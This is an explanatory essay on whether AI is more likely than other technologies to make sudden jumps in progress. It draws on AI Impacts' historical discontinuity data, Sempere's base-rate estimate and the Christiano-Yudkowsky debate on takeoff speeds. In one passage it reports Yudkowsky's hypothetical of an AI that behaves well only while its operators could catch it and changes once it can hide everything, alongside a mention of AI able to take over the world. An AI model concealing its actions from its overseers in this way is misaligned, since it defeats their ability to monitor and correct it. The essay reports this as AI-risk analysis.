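# Is AI more prone to sudden jumps in progress than other technologies?

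## How often has technology jumped ahead of its trend?

Most technologies improve in small steps, so someone who knows how fast ships or bridges have grown can make a fair guess at the next decade's record. Occasionally an invention far exceeds any such guess. Researchers call this a discontinuity, or a jump. People who study the future of artificial intelligence have disagreed for more than a decade about whether AI is more likely than other technologies to produce one. They care most about a jump near artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do.

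Much of the historical evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group founded by people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, and the University of California, Berkeley. A steady rise of AI could give societies time to adapt, as Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* explained, while a sudden one would leave little warning. A jump could also put one developer far ahead of everyone else. According to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a party could arguably gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead too large for rivals to check, only after a large discontinuity. If artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive through a jump, it is of little use to study when present trends will reach human level, and AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) recommends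 work on preparation and early warning instead.

A jump is different from a lasting change in speed. After the printing press came to Europe, the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43. Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), a summary of the AI Impacts work she co-authored, found no clear jump at the press itself, only a faster trend after it. Progress can also be fast without a jump. Between 1840 and 2015, engineers enormously increased the amount of information that telecommunication lines could carry over a distance, but they never got ten years ahead of the trend. Similarly, AI's "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from modest effects on the world to overwhelming ones, could be over within a few years without a jump if the trend was steep enough beforehand.

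### How AI Impacts measured a jump

The group wanted a base rate for jumps in technology generally, before considering what is special about AI. The rarer jumps are, the stronger the AI-specific reasons a forecaster needs to expect one in AI.

Its researchers first collected about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises, and offering bounties of $50 to $500 for good examples. For each case they took up, they looked for a metric with usable historical data, which was often the hard part. The effect of a cotton gin, for instance, could be measured by how much cotton a worker can clean in a day or by the cost of producing a dollar's worth of clean cotton, and one measure can jump without the other.

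With a series of records in hand, they estimated the past rate of progress at each point and asked how many years early the new record had come:

discontinuity = (new value − previous value) ÷ past progress per year − years since the previous value

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years ahead of the previous trend a development arrives. In its example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year, and a new development now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the calculation uses ratios instead of differences. If a technology doubles every ten years and a new version is eight times better than one from five years before, it represents three doublings, or 30 years of progress, and is 25 years early.

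The formula subtracts elapsed time, so a technology that stalls for a century and then catches up to its earlier trend does not count as having jumped. The group also excluded first appearances because they produce trivial jumps. The first scooter of a given brand, for example, takes the number of such scooters from zero to one, which would count as infinitely many years of progress in a day.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large. It also calls a discontinuity "robust" if a researcher judged that the new point lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. This test matters because many historical series are short or irregular, and it is not very surprising when a new point misses a poorly defined trend.

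Drawing the trend line takes a good deal of judgment. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* treats trends as linear or exponential unless the data very clearly have another shape, and does not generally search for curves that fit better. When progress speeds up, it usually adopts the faster rate as the baseline only once the new pattern has a third point.

### Ten large jumps in 38 trends

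The investigation covered 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans and book prices to particle accelerators. The researchers traced the discontinuities they found to 63 events. Ten of these produced a large and robust jump in at least one trend. The other 53 produced smaller or less clear jumps. Five of those 53, including the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa, produced jumps that were robust but moderate.

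| Year | Event | Record | Approximate size in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| 1858 | SS Great Eastern | Ship size | 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German artillery piece | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
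| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Bridge span | Over 100 |
| 1945 | First nuclear weapons | Explosive energy per unit of weight | 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | 500 |
| 1987 | YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic superconductor | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

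Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contained at least one large and robust jump. On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance of such a jump in any given year. Although these jumps were rare, they accounted for about 14% of the progress in an average trend.

AI Impacts describes its results as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. Its researchers were looking for discontinuities, and they asked the public for technologies that seemed to have leapt ahead and paid for good answers, so the 38 trends are far from a random sample of technologies. They also examined some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them, which would bias the results in the other direction, but the selection of promising cases probably has a larger effect.

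The yearly rate also depends on how one averages. The 0.1% figure is the average of the trends' individual rates. Pooling the years from all the trends gives about 0.02%, although a few series with thousands of poorly documented ancient years strongly influence that number.

Grace expected many small errors in the data, but would have been surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the ten events.

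### The Great Eastern and the choice of curve

The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the SS Great Eastern to carry passengers from Britain to the Far East. At its launch in 1858, it was about six times larger by volume than any other ship afloat. It is one of the most striking cases in the collection, and the one where the size of the jump depends most on a choice the researchers had to make.

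*Historic trends in ship size* (AI Impacts, 2019) found that the Great Eastern was 416 years ahead of the trend by tonnage (an old measure of cargo capacity) and 407 years ahead by displacement (the ship's weight). For lack of a long record of the world's largest ships, it used the largest ships of Britain's Royal Navy and extended their trend as an exponential curve. The true trend cannot have been much steeper than the naval one, because the RMS Persia, the largest ship in the world three years before the Great Eastern, was only slightly bigger than the biggest warships.

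But the naval data also fit a hyperbola, a curve that grows ever more steeply and reaches infinity at a finite date. Plotting 1 divided by the cube of tonnage against the year gives points close to a straight line, which reaches zero in about 1869. Taken literally, this means that ships of any size were due by then. The Great Eastern, launched in 1858, was therefore 11 years early by tonnage, the most this curve allows for a ship launched that year. By displacement, it was 13 years early. The warships' tonnage shows eleven moderate jumps relative to the usual linear and exponential trends, but none relative to the hyperbola.

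Neither curve is fully satisfying. The hyperbola follows the record closely, but it predicts infinitely large ships, so it was bound to fail soon. The researchers preferred the exponential because technological progress is usually exponential, and they knew of no reason for ship size to be an exception.

Nuño Sempere, an independent researcher, also studied the Great Eastern, but measured how long its record stood instead of using curves. The ship was 211 metres long, and nobody built a longer one until 1899. Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* counts this as a discontinuity of about 40 years. It also covers the time needed to travel around the world, where the scale matters as much as the curve. The first trip by aircraft, in 1931, was 11 years early if progress is measured in days saved, and 40.5 years early if every halving of the journey time counts as equal progress.

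So a figure such as "400 years" depends partly on the ship and partly on the curve someone fitted to its predecessors. The jump was still real. Even on the hyperbola, the Great Eastern was about as early as a ship could possibly be, and shipbuilders needed four decades to outdo it. But the case is a reason to doubt the exact number, and to doubt any verdict on a jump that doesn't state the curve behind it. Claims about jumps in AI also depend on a choice of curve.

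### Where jumps tend to occur

The Great Eastern was a commercial failure. Its owners never filled its holds, ran it at a loss for years, and sold it in 1864 to a company that used it to lay telegraph cable, including the second transatlantic cable in the table above. Several other technologies that made large jumps on one measure also did poorly on others. The Paris Gun fired a shell about 25 miles into the air when the previous record was around one mile, but the payload was small, the barrel wore out quickly and the gunners could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. The first transatlantic telegraph cable broke down after about a month. It took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message, and at that rate a ship would have been faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words.

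The statistics show the same pattern. AI Impacts sorted its metrics by how close they came to measuring what people want. A "feature" is a desirable quality that is not the main point of the activity, such as the size of a ship. A "value" metric, such as the real price of books, approximates the worth of the whole thing once costs are included. The 16 metrics of product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, against 0.7 for the other 22. The ratio was about the same for large discontinuities, at 2 against 0.3. The three value metrics had none.

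A plausible reason is that a determined builder can push one feature to an extreme by giving up other things, whereas a measure of overall value includes those losses. Grace suspected something like this with the Paris Gun, since gunmakers may have been able to shoot that high for some time without finding it worthwhile. Rick Korzekwa, a director of AI Impacts, later similarly concluded that the heights of tall buildings hardly tracked the underlying technology. After the great pyramids, builders put up nothing taller for nearly four thousand years.

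For AI, this pattern would suggest looking for jumps in scores on particular tasks before looking for them in economic value. But the evidence that value grows smoothly is thin. It comes from only three metrics, which Grace notes were especially hard to measure, so the researchers could easily have missed a jump. They may also have picked product features because people had already noticed something odd in those trends.

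Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their growth rate at some point, and in fourteen of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 ceramic and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. Airspeed records rose by 16 miles per hour a year until the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, set a new record in 1956. After that, they rose by 129 miles per hour a year.

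If the link is real, a jump suggests that more fast progress is coming. This would fit Korzekwa's observation, in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022), that the first version of a new technology is almost always of little practical use, but that the technology then improves very quickly. However, Grace made the count at a glance and advised checking it before relying on it. The method may also explain part of the link. The researchers kept the old, slow baseline until the third point of a new trend, so a sudden acceleration could register as one or two jumps before they updated the baseline.

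The dates offer little support for the idea that jumps become more frequent as technology speeds up. Most jumps in the collection happened after 1800, but records are also much better for that period, and seven of the nine robust events since 1900 had happened by 1960. The collection contains only two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, and neither had a jump of even ten years.

### A second estimate

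When AI Impacts had only about five verified examples, it called the base rate for large discontinuities "extremely low". By April 2020, Grace had concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". She had earlier taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that few existed. Then the researchers received better suggestions, and they found many discontinuities in places where they had not been looking for any.

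Still, cases chosen for being surprising can't provide a proper base rate, as Sempere pointed out when writing about the Great Eastern. Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* therefore started with a list of 50 technologies that Wikipedia's editors had assembled for their own purposes. It included candles, condoms and roller coasters as well as radar and spaceflight. After reading about each, mostly on Wikipedia, Sempere judged that 19 had probably had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the discontinuities, or 24% of the list, looked "big".

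These were quick personal judgments, not based on measured trends, and Sempere assumed that only about a third of the twelve would count as large and robust under AI Impacts' stricter test. That leaves four technologies in fifty, which Sempere rounded up to 10%. Counting from 1750, or from a technology's beginnings if those came later, the average wait for a first big jump was 88 years, which implies a chance of roughly 1% a year for a technology that has one at some point. Multiplying 10% by 1% gives a 0.1% chance per year for a technology we know nothing else about. This matches AI Impacts' figure, but the match is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Sempere took the one-third share from AI Impacts' finding of 32%.

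A researcher from the AI Impacts project replied in the comments that the estimate seemed reasonable but might be too high, though part of the reply supported a higher estimate. Eight of Sempere's fifty technologies were also in AI Impacts' collection, and excluding one doubtful case, three of the remaining seven had large and robust jumps. That is more than a third, which by itself would raise the estimate slightly. The researcher thought the estimate might still be too high because some entries, such as robotics, cover many separate technologies. Even if jumps are very rare, at least one of those technologies is likely to have jumped at some time, so the rate for a single technology would be much lower. Sempere checked the list and found big discontinuities in 24% of the broad entries and 24% of the narrow ones. This doesn't support the researcher's concern, but there are too few cases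 to rule it out.

Another commenter thought the exercise was nearly useless, arguing that with enough archival research and enough variables to choose from, one can make almost anything look continuous. The commenter added that it helps little if a few specialists watched a number climb while everyone else was surprised. Sempere replied that the list did not come from that kind of research, and that wartime radar, for example, still counted as a big jump even though it improved gradually over many versions. The objection does matter when the concern is warning, because people can use a smooth trend to anticipate a jump only if they follow the right graph and understand what it implies.

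For AI, Sempere raised the 10% to about 30%, with a yearly chance of perhaps 2% if AI is a technology that jumps at all, but admitted that this was a forecaster's hunch. All these figures refer to a jump at any time in a technology's history. At 0.1% a year, the chance of a large and robust jump in a given decade is about 1%. The chance of one just as AI reaches human level is smaller still, unless something about AI, or about that stage of its development, makes a jump more likely than usual.

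## Which features of AI might make it jump?

In February 2018, Katja Grace started collecting reasons to expect a jump near AGI. People had argued about this for years, often in private, and she was disappointed by how few had changed their minds. She wrote in *Will AI see sudden progress?* (Grace, 2018) that none of the arguments had convinced her yet, but that she was probably missing something, since many people who had thought about the question disagreed with her. AI Impacts published the list with a reply to each argument and, in most cases, the evidence that would change the group's mind.

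### Payoff thresholds

A technology's usefulness can jump even when its performance improves smoothly. Boats may travel a little farther every year, but they are useless for reaching the next island until their range is long enough. A payoff threshold is a level of performance at which usefulness rises sharply, such as the range needed to reach that island.

Two of the ten large jumps in AI Impacts' historical collection seem to have happened this way. In 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew non-stop across the Atlantic at around four times the record speed for ocean liners, which had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane, in 1903, had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record average for a liner in 1909. Grace calculated that if it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of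 the ships, too little to count as a jump. But the first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and the crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles. By the time aeroplanes had that range, their speed had been rising for sixteen years, and all of this progress entered the Atlantic record at once. *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* reports only one jump of more than ten years in the airspeed record itself between 1903 and 1976, and it came in 1956.

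The 1957 missile had to be fast to go far, because a ballistic missile flies unpowered for most of its journey, like a thrown stone. By Grace's rough calculation, the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots. The Lockheed Constellation, an aeroplane that set the record in 1945, flew at 288 knots. So even if rockets improved gradually, the first one to cross the ocean would be far faster than aeroplanes, unless aeroplanes had caught up by then. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates that the Soviet R-7 averaged about 10,000 knots.

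Grace points out that someone watching the trends could have predicted this jump. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aeroplane speeds, and anyone could calculate the speed a rocket needed for intercontinental range. She leaves open whether such thresholds are common in technology.

Something similar could happen with AI if a skill improved for years but began to matter only once systems were reliable enough to work alone.

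### What if everyone sees the threshold coming?

AI Impacts replies that people will spend more to reach a threshold if they know that crossing it brings a large gain, and that the extra cost will use up much of that gain. Suppose a gun becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres per second, and existing guns manage 100. Manufacturers will be willing to build a gun that crosses the threshold even if it costs nearly a hundred times as much to produce. If they succeed at that price, bullet speed jumps, but buyers get little more for their money. This would explain why AI Impacts found so many jumps in product features and none in its few measures of overall value.

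Nuclear weapons roughly fit this account. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 had about 4,500 times the power of the same weight of TNT, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The improvement in cost is much less clear. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the same explosive energy from an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800, counting only the expense of making one more bomb. Spreading the whole cost of the Manhattan Project over the nine bombs built by the end of 1946 raises the figure to $111,000. The comparison is rough and probably makes the atomic bomb look too expensive relative to TNT, because the TNT price covers only the explosive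 and not the rest of a conventional bomb.

The gun makers in the example know exactly where the threshold is and have time to work towards it, but the builders of the atomic bomb had little notice. Physicists mostly came to believe that such weapons were possible from about 1939, and the United States tried to build them almost as soon as it realised they were feasible. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, concluded that by the time scientists discovered the bomb was possible, it was already worth building. There had been no long period of rising effort beforehand to spread out the gain.

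Even so, the first bombs were not cheap. One of Grace's guesses is that they could have cost much less, but a country at war was willing to pay for speed until the cost advantage was gone. The project cost roughly 1% of America's 1943 GDP, spread over several years. If this is right, a few years' notice can be enough for spending to rise to match the value of a prize, provided someone is rich and hurried enough, but this argument fails when a threshold comes without notice.

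AI developers know that AGI would be valuable, so they have good reason to spend heavily on reaching it, but they may not know which improvement will get them there. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the website for their 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that nobody knows where AI's thresholds are or how close current systems are to them. They suggest that better long-term memory, the ability to keep learning, or AI that can build better AI might turn out to be a missing piece.

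Their analogy is a nuclear chain reaction. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which may split further atoms. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads to fewer than one new neutron on average, and grows if it leads to more than one. Adding a little uranium can move this average smoothly from just below one to just above it. If the reaction starts with a thousand neutrons, an average of 0.99 leaves practically none after a thousand generations, while an average of 1.01 gives about 21 million.

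A nuclear chain reaction shows how a small change in a cause can completely change the outcome. By AI Impacts' definitions, however, crossing the threshold is a change in the growth rate and not a jump, because the number of neutrons rises smoothly even above it. The change seems sudden because a generation of neutrons lasts a tiny fraction of a second. An AI that crossed a similar threshold would surprise its developers like this only if the growth that followed was fast compared with the months they need to train and test a new system.

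It is also unclear whether criticality caused the atomic bomb's jump in power. AI Impacts attributes the jump mainly to the enormous gap in energy between chemical and nuclear reactions. Grace had argued that the need for a critical mass also ruled out weak early versions. A commenter objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible, citing the Davy Crockett, an American weapon with the power of only ten tons of TNT. Another replied that even this was very powerful for its weight.

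AI Impacts considers the payoff argument weak, and would consider it only slightly stronger if jumps in value turned out to be common. AI Impacts would still need a reason to think that AGI in particular has a threshold at which its value jumps.

### Many abilities at once

AI might jump if intelligence depends on a single discovery. Inventors may find a simple technology in one or two steps, and if it is also valuable, each step may bring huge progress. AI Impacts lists some reasons to think intelligence is simple. Intelligence evolved relatively quickly, and a large class of intellectual work may require little beyond the mental moves needed to play Go. But deep learning, the method behind current AI, may already be that discovery. If so, what remains is mostly to add hardware, which would ordinarily produce gradual progress.

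AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, but large jumps are rare. To be persuaded, it would need a strong reason to think that intelligence is simple even compared with other inventions, and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

The last step in building AI could matter a lot even if intelligence is complicated. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map disagreements about AI risk, compares such a step to adding a machine's missing gears. It gives the example of whole brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a particular brain. Completing 99% of the work would presumably produce far less than 99% of a working mind.

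Soares expects jumps to come from new designs. In comments reproduced in the LessWrong discussion *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, he expected some new systems to improve along much steeper curves than their predecessors and quickly overtake them. The developers of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself several board games, had rebuilt the design of an earlier Go program rather than just training it more. Grace replied that one system doing much better than the previous one was what she usually meant by a discontinuity. How steeply a system improves during training matters only if the finished system is far ahead of the previous one. So they disagree about how often a new design will be that much better, and the possibility of steeper curves doesn't settle that question.

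AI abilities might also arrive together because they depend on the same few factors. The economist Robin Hanson expects intelligence to consist of many tools, most of them narrow, which developers will have to find one at a time. Rohin Shah disagreed in issue 80 of the *Alignment Newsletter*. In Shah's model, a few underlying factors, such as the ability to absorb culture, let people learn so many tasks, and almost every task requires these factors at close to human level. When AI reaches that level, it will "suddenly" begin to beat people at many tasks. Shah nevertheless thought a gradual takeoff much more likely than a discontinuous one. The sudden rise would be in the number of tasks at which AI is superhuman. Shah considered that number a poor measure of progress because it barely rises until AI is nearly at human level.

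An AI system's success rate on long tasks can rise sharply even when its error rate per step falls steadily. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the task only 0.5% of the time, since 0.9 to the power of 50 is about 0.005. At 99% per step, it will succeed 60% of the time. If the error rate starts at 10% and halves every year, the success rate goes from 0.5% to 8%, 28%, 53% and then 73%. Someone who tested the system only at the beginning and end of those four years would see a useless system become a useful one.

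Tasks also differ in length, which spreads the effect over time. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 90% of ten-step tasks but fewer than 1% of 500-step tasks.

Researchers had a similar argument about language models. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues reported "emergent abilities" that appeared abruptly as models grew. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that most of these came from all-or-nothing scoring and disappeared under measures that gave partial credit. But in 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that even with smoother scoring, performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's pretraining loss (how badly it predicts unseen text after its first stage of training) fell below a certain level.

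AI could also cause a jump through what AI Impacts calls "uneven skills". A machine must be good enough at every part of a job to replace a person, and by then it may be far better than people at some parts. For example, when self-driving cars are safe enough for every road, they may be much better than human drivers at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when the cars become common.

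AI Impacts answers that this should happen whenever one kind of process replaces another, and that large jumps are rare although such replacements are not very rare. People can also use a machine's strengths before the machine is ready to replace them. Drivers already navigate by computer, so navigation will not suddenly improve when cars drive themselves. This works for only some skills. For example, a human driver can't use the quick reactions of a computer that steers badly.

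The group said it would reconsider if it had overlooked a trend of similar jumps elsewhere. It later found some candidates. In 1919, aeroplanes were already much faster than ships when they finally had the range to compete with them, and missiles overtook aeroplanes in the same way. The first transatlantic telegraph cable also took over a job from ships. These cases make the argument stronger than it looked in 2018, but they all come from Atlantic crossings, which is a narrow basis for a general rule.

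### How wide is the human range?

People do most of the world's intellectual work, so a machine's value might jump from little to a great deal as it goes from slightly worse than people to slightly better. This "human-competition threshold" would explain why AI differs from other new technologies, which seldom overtake anything so widespread and important.

AI Impacts doubts that there is a single threshold, because people differ in skill. A program that translates worse than the best translator may still compete with a mediocre one. How a program compares with people also varies from task to task, and an employer can often give a machine some of the work without replacing anybody. The group would reconsider if the human range turned out to be very narrow in some ability that matters for almost every task.

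Yudkowsky has argued that the range of human intelligence is narrow. On a scale that includes animals and possible machines, he places a "village idiot" close to Einstein because their brains are nearly identical. If he is right, AI might spend a long time below human level and then pass through the whole human range almost at once.

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, objected that the similarity between the brains of the least and most able people is little evidence of how hard it is to design a better brain. She imagined a yard full of rocket cars, some of which barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. An afternoon's repairs might make one of these fast, but someone whose first car is just as slow may be two centuries of engineering away from a rocket car. Likewise, the least able people may have the same brain design as the most able, but with more faults.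 New harmful mutations appear in every generation, so intelligence would vary somewhat even if the design were very hard to improve.

This objection also weakens the opposite argument. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites evidence that human performance varies widely, such as a 1957 finding that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. But it also acknowledges that such differences are weak evidence of how quickly AI will progress. The time AI has taken to cross the human range is more useful evidence.

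AI Impacts collected such times in a series of case studies, mostly from 2020, on the *Time for AI to cross the human performance range*. The activities include chess, English draughts, Go, the video game StarCraft and two tasks that involve judging images. In ImageNet classification, a program has five guesses at what a photograph shows. In diabetic retinopathy detection, it looks for signs of an eye disease.

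| Activity | Starting level | Level reached | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Superhuman, 2006 | About 49 |
| English draughts | Beginner, by 1961 | Superhuman, 1994 | 33 to 38 |
| Go | Beginner, by 1987 | Superhuman, 2017 | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | High professional, 2018 | About 21 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below expert | Expert | About 10 |
| ImageNet | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 |

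The first complete chess program seems to have played at about the level of a human beginner. Chess programs therefore spent almost no time below the human range and about half a century inside it, the opposite of what Yudkowsky's picture suggests. Progress on ImageNet fits his picture better, since image classifiers took over 14 years to match an untrained person and only three more to match a trained one.

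Scott Alexander, on the blog Slate Star Codex, found Grace's earlier data on AI crossing the human range very convincing but still felt the "common-sense force" of Yudkowsky's argument. The data show that AI has no general tendency to cross the range quickly. They are less useful for predicting how long the next crossing will take, because the slowest cases are all board games and much of that progress came when computers were far weaker. AI can also cross the range quickly without a jump. On ImageNet, it did so in three years and was never ten years ahead of its trend.

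Differences between tasks may spread the crossing out less than AI Impacts' reply suggests. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete about half the time, based on how long they take humans. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that in March 2025 this length was between 50 and 200 minutes in software, mathematics contests and science questions. It was about fifty times shorter for tasks that involved using a computer or a website. AI was clearly not approaching human level everywhere at once. But these lengths were doubling every few months, and at one doubling every four months, a fiftyfold gap is only about two years of progress.

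### Cheap copies

Once a developer has a working AGI, making more copies costs very little. AI Impacts calls this "deployment scaling". The developer could soon put huge numbers of artificial minds to work, which sounds like a jump in the world's total intelligence.

Almost every product, however, takes much more effort to develop than to copy, and software is especially easy to copy. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers without causing a jump, because those computers already have players that are nearly as good. Similarly, if a company replaces a million copies of an AI system with a million copies of one that is 10% better, the total improves by 10%. If the new system is ten times better, the total improves tenfold just as quickly. AI Impacts therefore thinks that copying can amplify a jump but can't start one, and that the argument fails unless there is already some other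 large discontinuity.

A variant of the argument starts from the computing power needed to develop an AI. Searching for a good design probably takes much more than training one system, and training takes much more than running it, so a developer who finds the right design will already have enough hardware to run a great many copies. AI Impacts gives a similar reply here. If the previous design was nearly as good, the same hardware could already have been running many copies of that. Spare hardware makes a sudden difference only when the new system can do important work that the old one could not do at any scale. However, AI Impacts thought it more likely in this case that it had missed a stronger version of the argument.

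## Does human evolution point to a jump, or will AI follow its trends?

In its replies about cheap copies and spare hardware, AI Impacts assumes that the last systems before AGI will be nearly as good as AGI. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known case for this assumption in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". Robin Hanson had argued for gradual progress against Yudkowsky ten years earlier, and Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as Hanson's successor in that debate. Yudkowsky replied to the essay passage by passage in September 2021, and he and Christiano then argued about it directly.

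### A slightly worse AI comes first

Christiano reasons that because a slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build, before anyone builds an extremely intelligent AI, someone will build one that is a little less intelligent. He expects this weaker AI to have most of the same effect, with economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. If so, the extremely intelligent AI will arrive in a world that AI is already changing very quickly.

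Developers also have a financial reason to build the weaker version first. Christiano argued that if someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth raising half as much six months earlier to train one that could "merely radically transform the world". Whoever did so would have had six months of enormous profits.

Christiano calls this a "slow takeoff", though he expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research until growth becomes explosive. He denies only that the world will jump there from something like its present state. In the 2021 debate, he imagined AI that makes the whole field of AI research twice as fast, then twice as fast again six months later, and again three months after that. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, all the later ones fit into the year after the first. This curve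 resembles the hyperbola that fits the tonnage of British warships. It is extremely steep, but someone who had plotted its earlier points could anticipate the later ones.

### Testing the claim with world output

To make the disagreement testable, Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. At 3% growth a year, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be far outside modern experience.

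AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looked for past accelerations that would have failed the same test over longer periods, and found two apparent cases. World output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC, having never before doubled within four thousand years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, with no sign that it had previously doubled within 24,000 years. Christiano had meant his threshold to exceed any precedent and accepted that he had been wrong, though he was sceptical of the numbers. Estimates of output in those millennia are sparse and depend heavily on guesses about population.

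Another weakness of Christiano's test is that it measures how quickly people adopt AI as well as how quickly AI improves. Yudkowsky expects ordinary economic growth to continue until a powerful AI suddenly kills everyone, partly because he thinks regulation will keep weaker systems from changing much. He pointed out that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and that most of the remaining delay was bureaucratic. If he is right about regulation, takeoff could be fast by the test even if the technology improved smoothly.

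When he wrote the essay, Christiano put the probability of a fast takeoff, by this test, at about 30%. He later raised it to 40–50% in a comment on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a post which argued that AI might barely affect GDP until it was close to transforming the economy. His comment included a simple model in which AI can fully replace human work, so world output is the sum of what people and AI produce. If AI's output triples every year, world output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Four years before AI matches human output, it produces only about 1% as much as people do, so world output roughly doubles over those four years. With a little ordinary growth, the takeoff barely counts as slow.

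If AI's output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling of world output starts when AI produces half as much as people. By then, world output has grown by only about half over the previous four years, not counting ordinary growth, so the takeoff counts as fast. Output grows smoothly in both cases, and the classification changes because AI's output grows faster in the second.

Christiano thought AI's output was growing more than threefold a year. He expected this growth to slow, because people and AI are more productive together, new computers take time to build, and investment cannot keep rising so quickly. But companies might use most of their AI for AI research, which would speed up progress. Almost all the probability he gave to a fast takeoff was for cases near the boundary. His probability for scenarios that amount to "teleportation" past the intermediate stages was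 below 10% and had been falling. His higher number therefore does not mean he had come to expect a jump.

### Can most of the technology have little of the effect?

Yudkowsky accepts that there will always be a precursor, but he thinks Christiano is wrong to assume that a system with 95% of the technology will have at least 10% of the impact. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became critical, it was almost critical but produced hardly any power. No cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas had a tenth of its transactions a year earlier, and the Wright brothers did not first build an aeroplane that flew a fifth as fast.

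He adds that an AI's circumstances can change its behaviour abruptly. An AI that can hide 95% of what it does from its operators has a reason to behave well, because they would catch it if it didn't, but it loses that reason once it can hide everything. This would be a payoff threshold for the AI itself, and its operators might see nothing unusual beforehand.

Some of these examples are weaker than they look. Bitcoin competed with other products for the same users, so its success is weak evidence of how smoothly a whole industry grows. Yudkowsky himself conceded that industries sometimes make money on the way to a great invention. The first aeroplane could do something its predecessors couldn't, but aeroplanes needed sixteen more years of improvement before one crossed the Atlantic non-stop.

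Christiano made a similar point about Codex, an AI coding assistant that had recently appeared. He said the important question is whether people build the first working version of a technology before or after the point when it would have a big impact. He thought Codex had arrived somewhat before that point, since it was still not useful, and expected a series of gradually less "crappy" assistants that would greatly speed up programming. He also expected companies to spend trillions of dollars on AI and computer hardware, which would leave fewer cheap improvements for one team to find. AlphaGo, the Go program that Yudkowsky cited as a break in the trend, came from a field where few people had spent much money.

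The first step of Christiano's argument is nearly true by definition, but it holds whether the weaker system exists five years earlier or two hours earlier. The step from a nearly equal system to a nearly equal effect is an assumption. It requires that AI be useful while it still lacks some abilities, that people be willing and allowed to use it, and that they have enough time to do so before the next system replaces it.

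### Humans and chimpanzees

Christiano considered human evolution the best argument against his view. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human brain and is built similarly, but chimpanzees have no science and very little technology. If the last system before AGI is like a chimpanzee, it will be nearly useless, and a modest improvement to it could transform the world.

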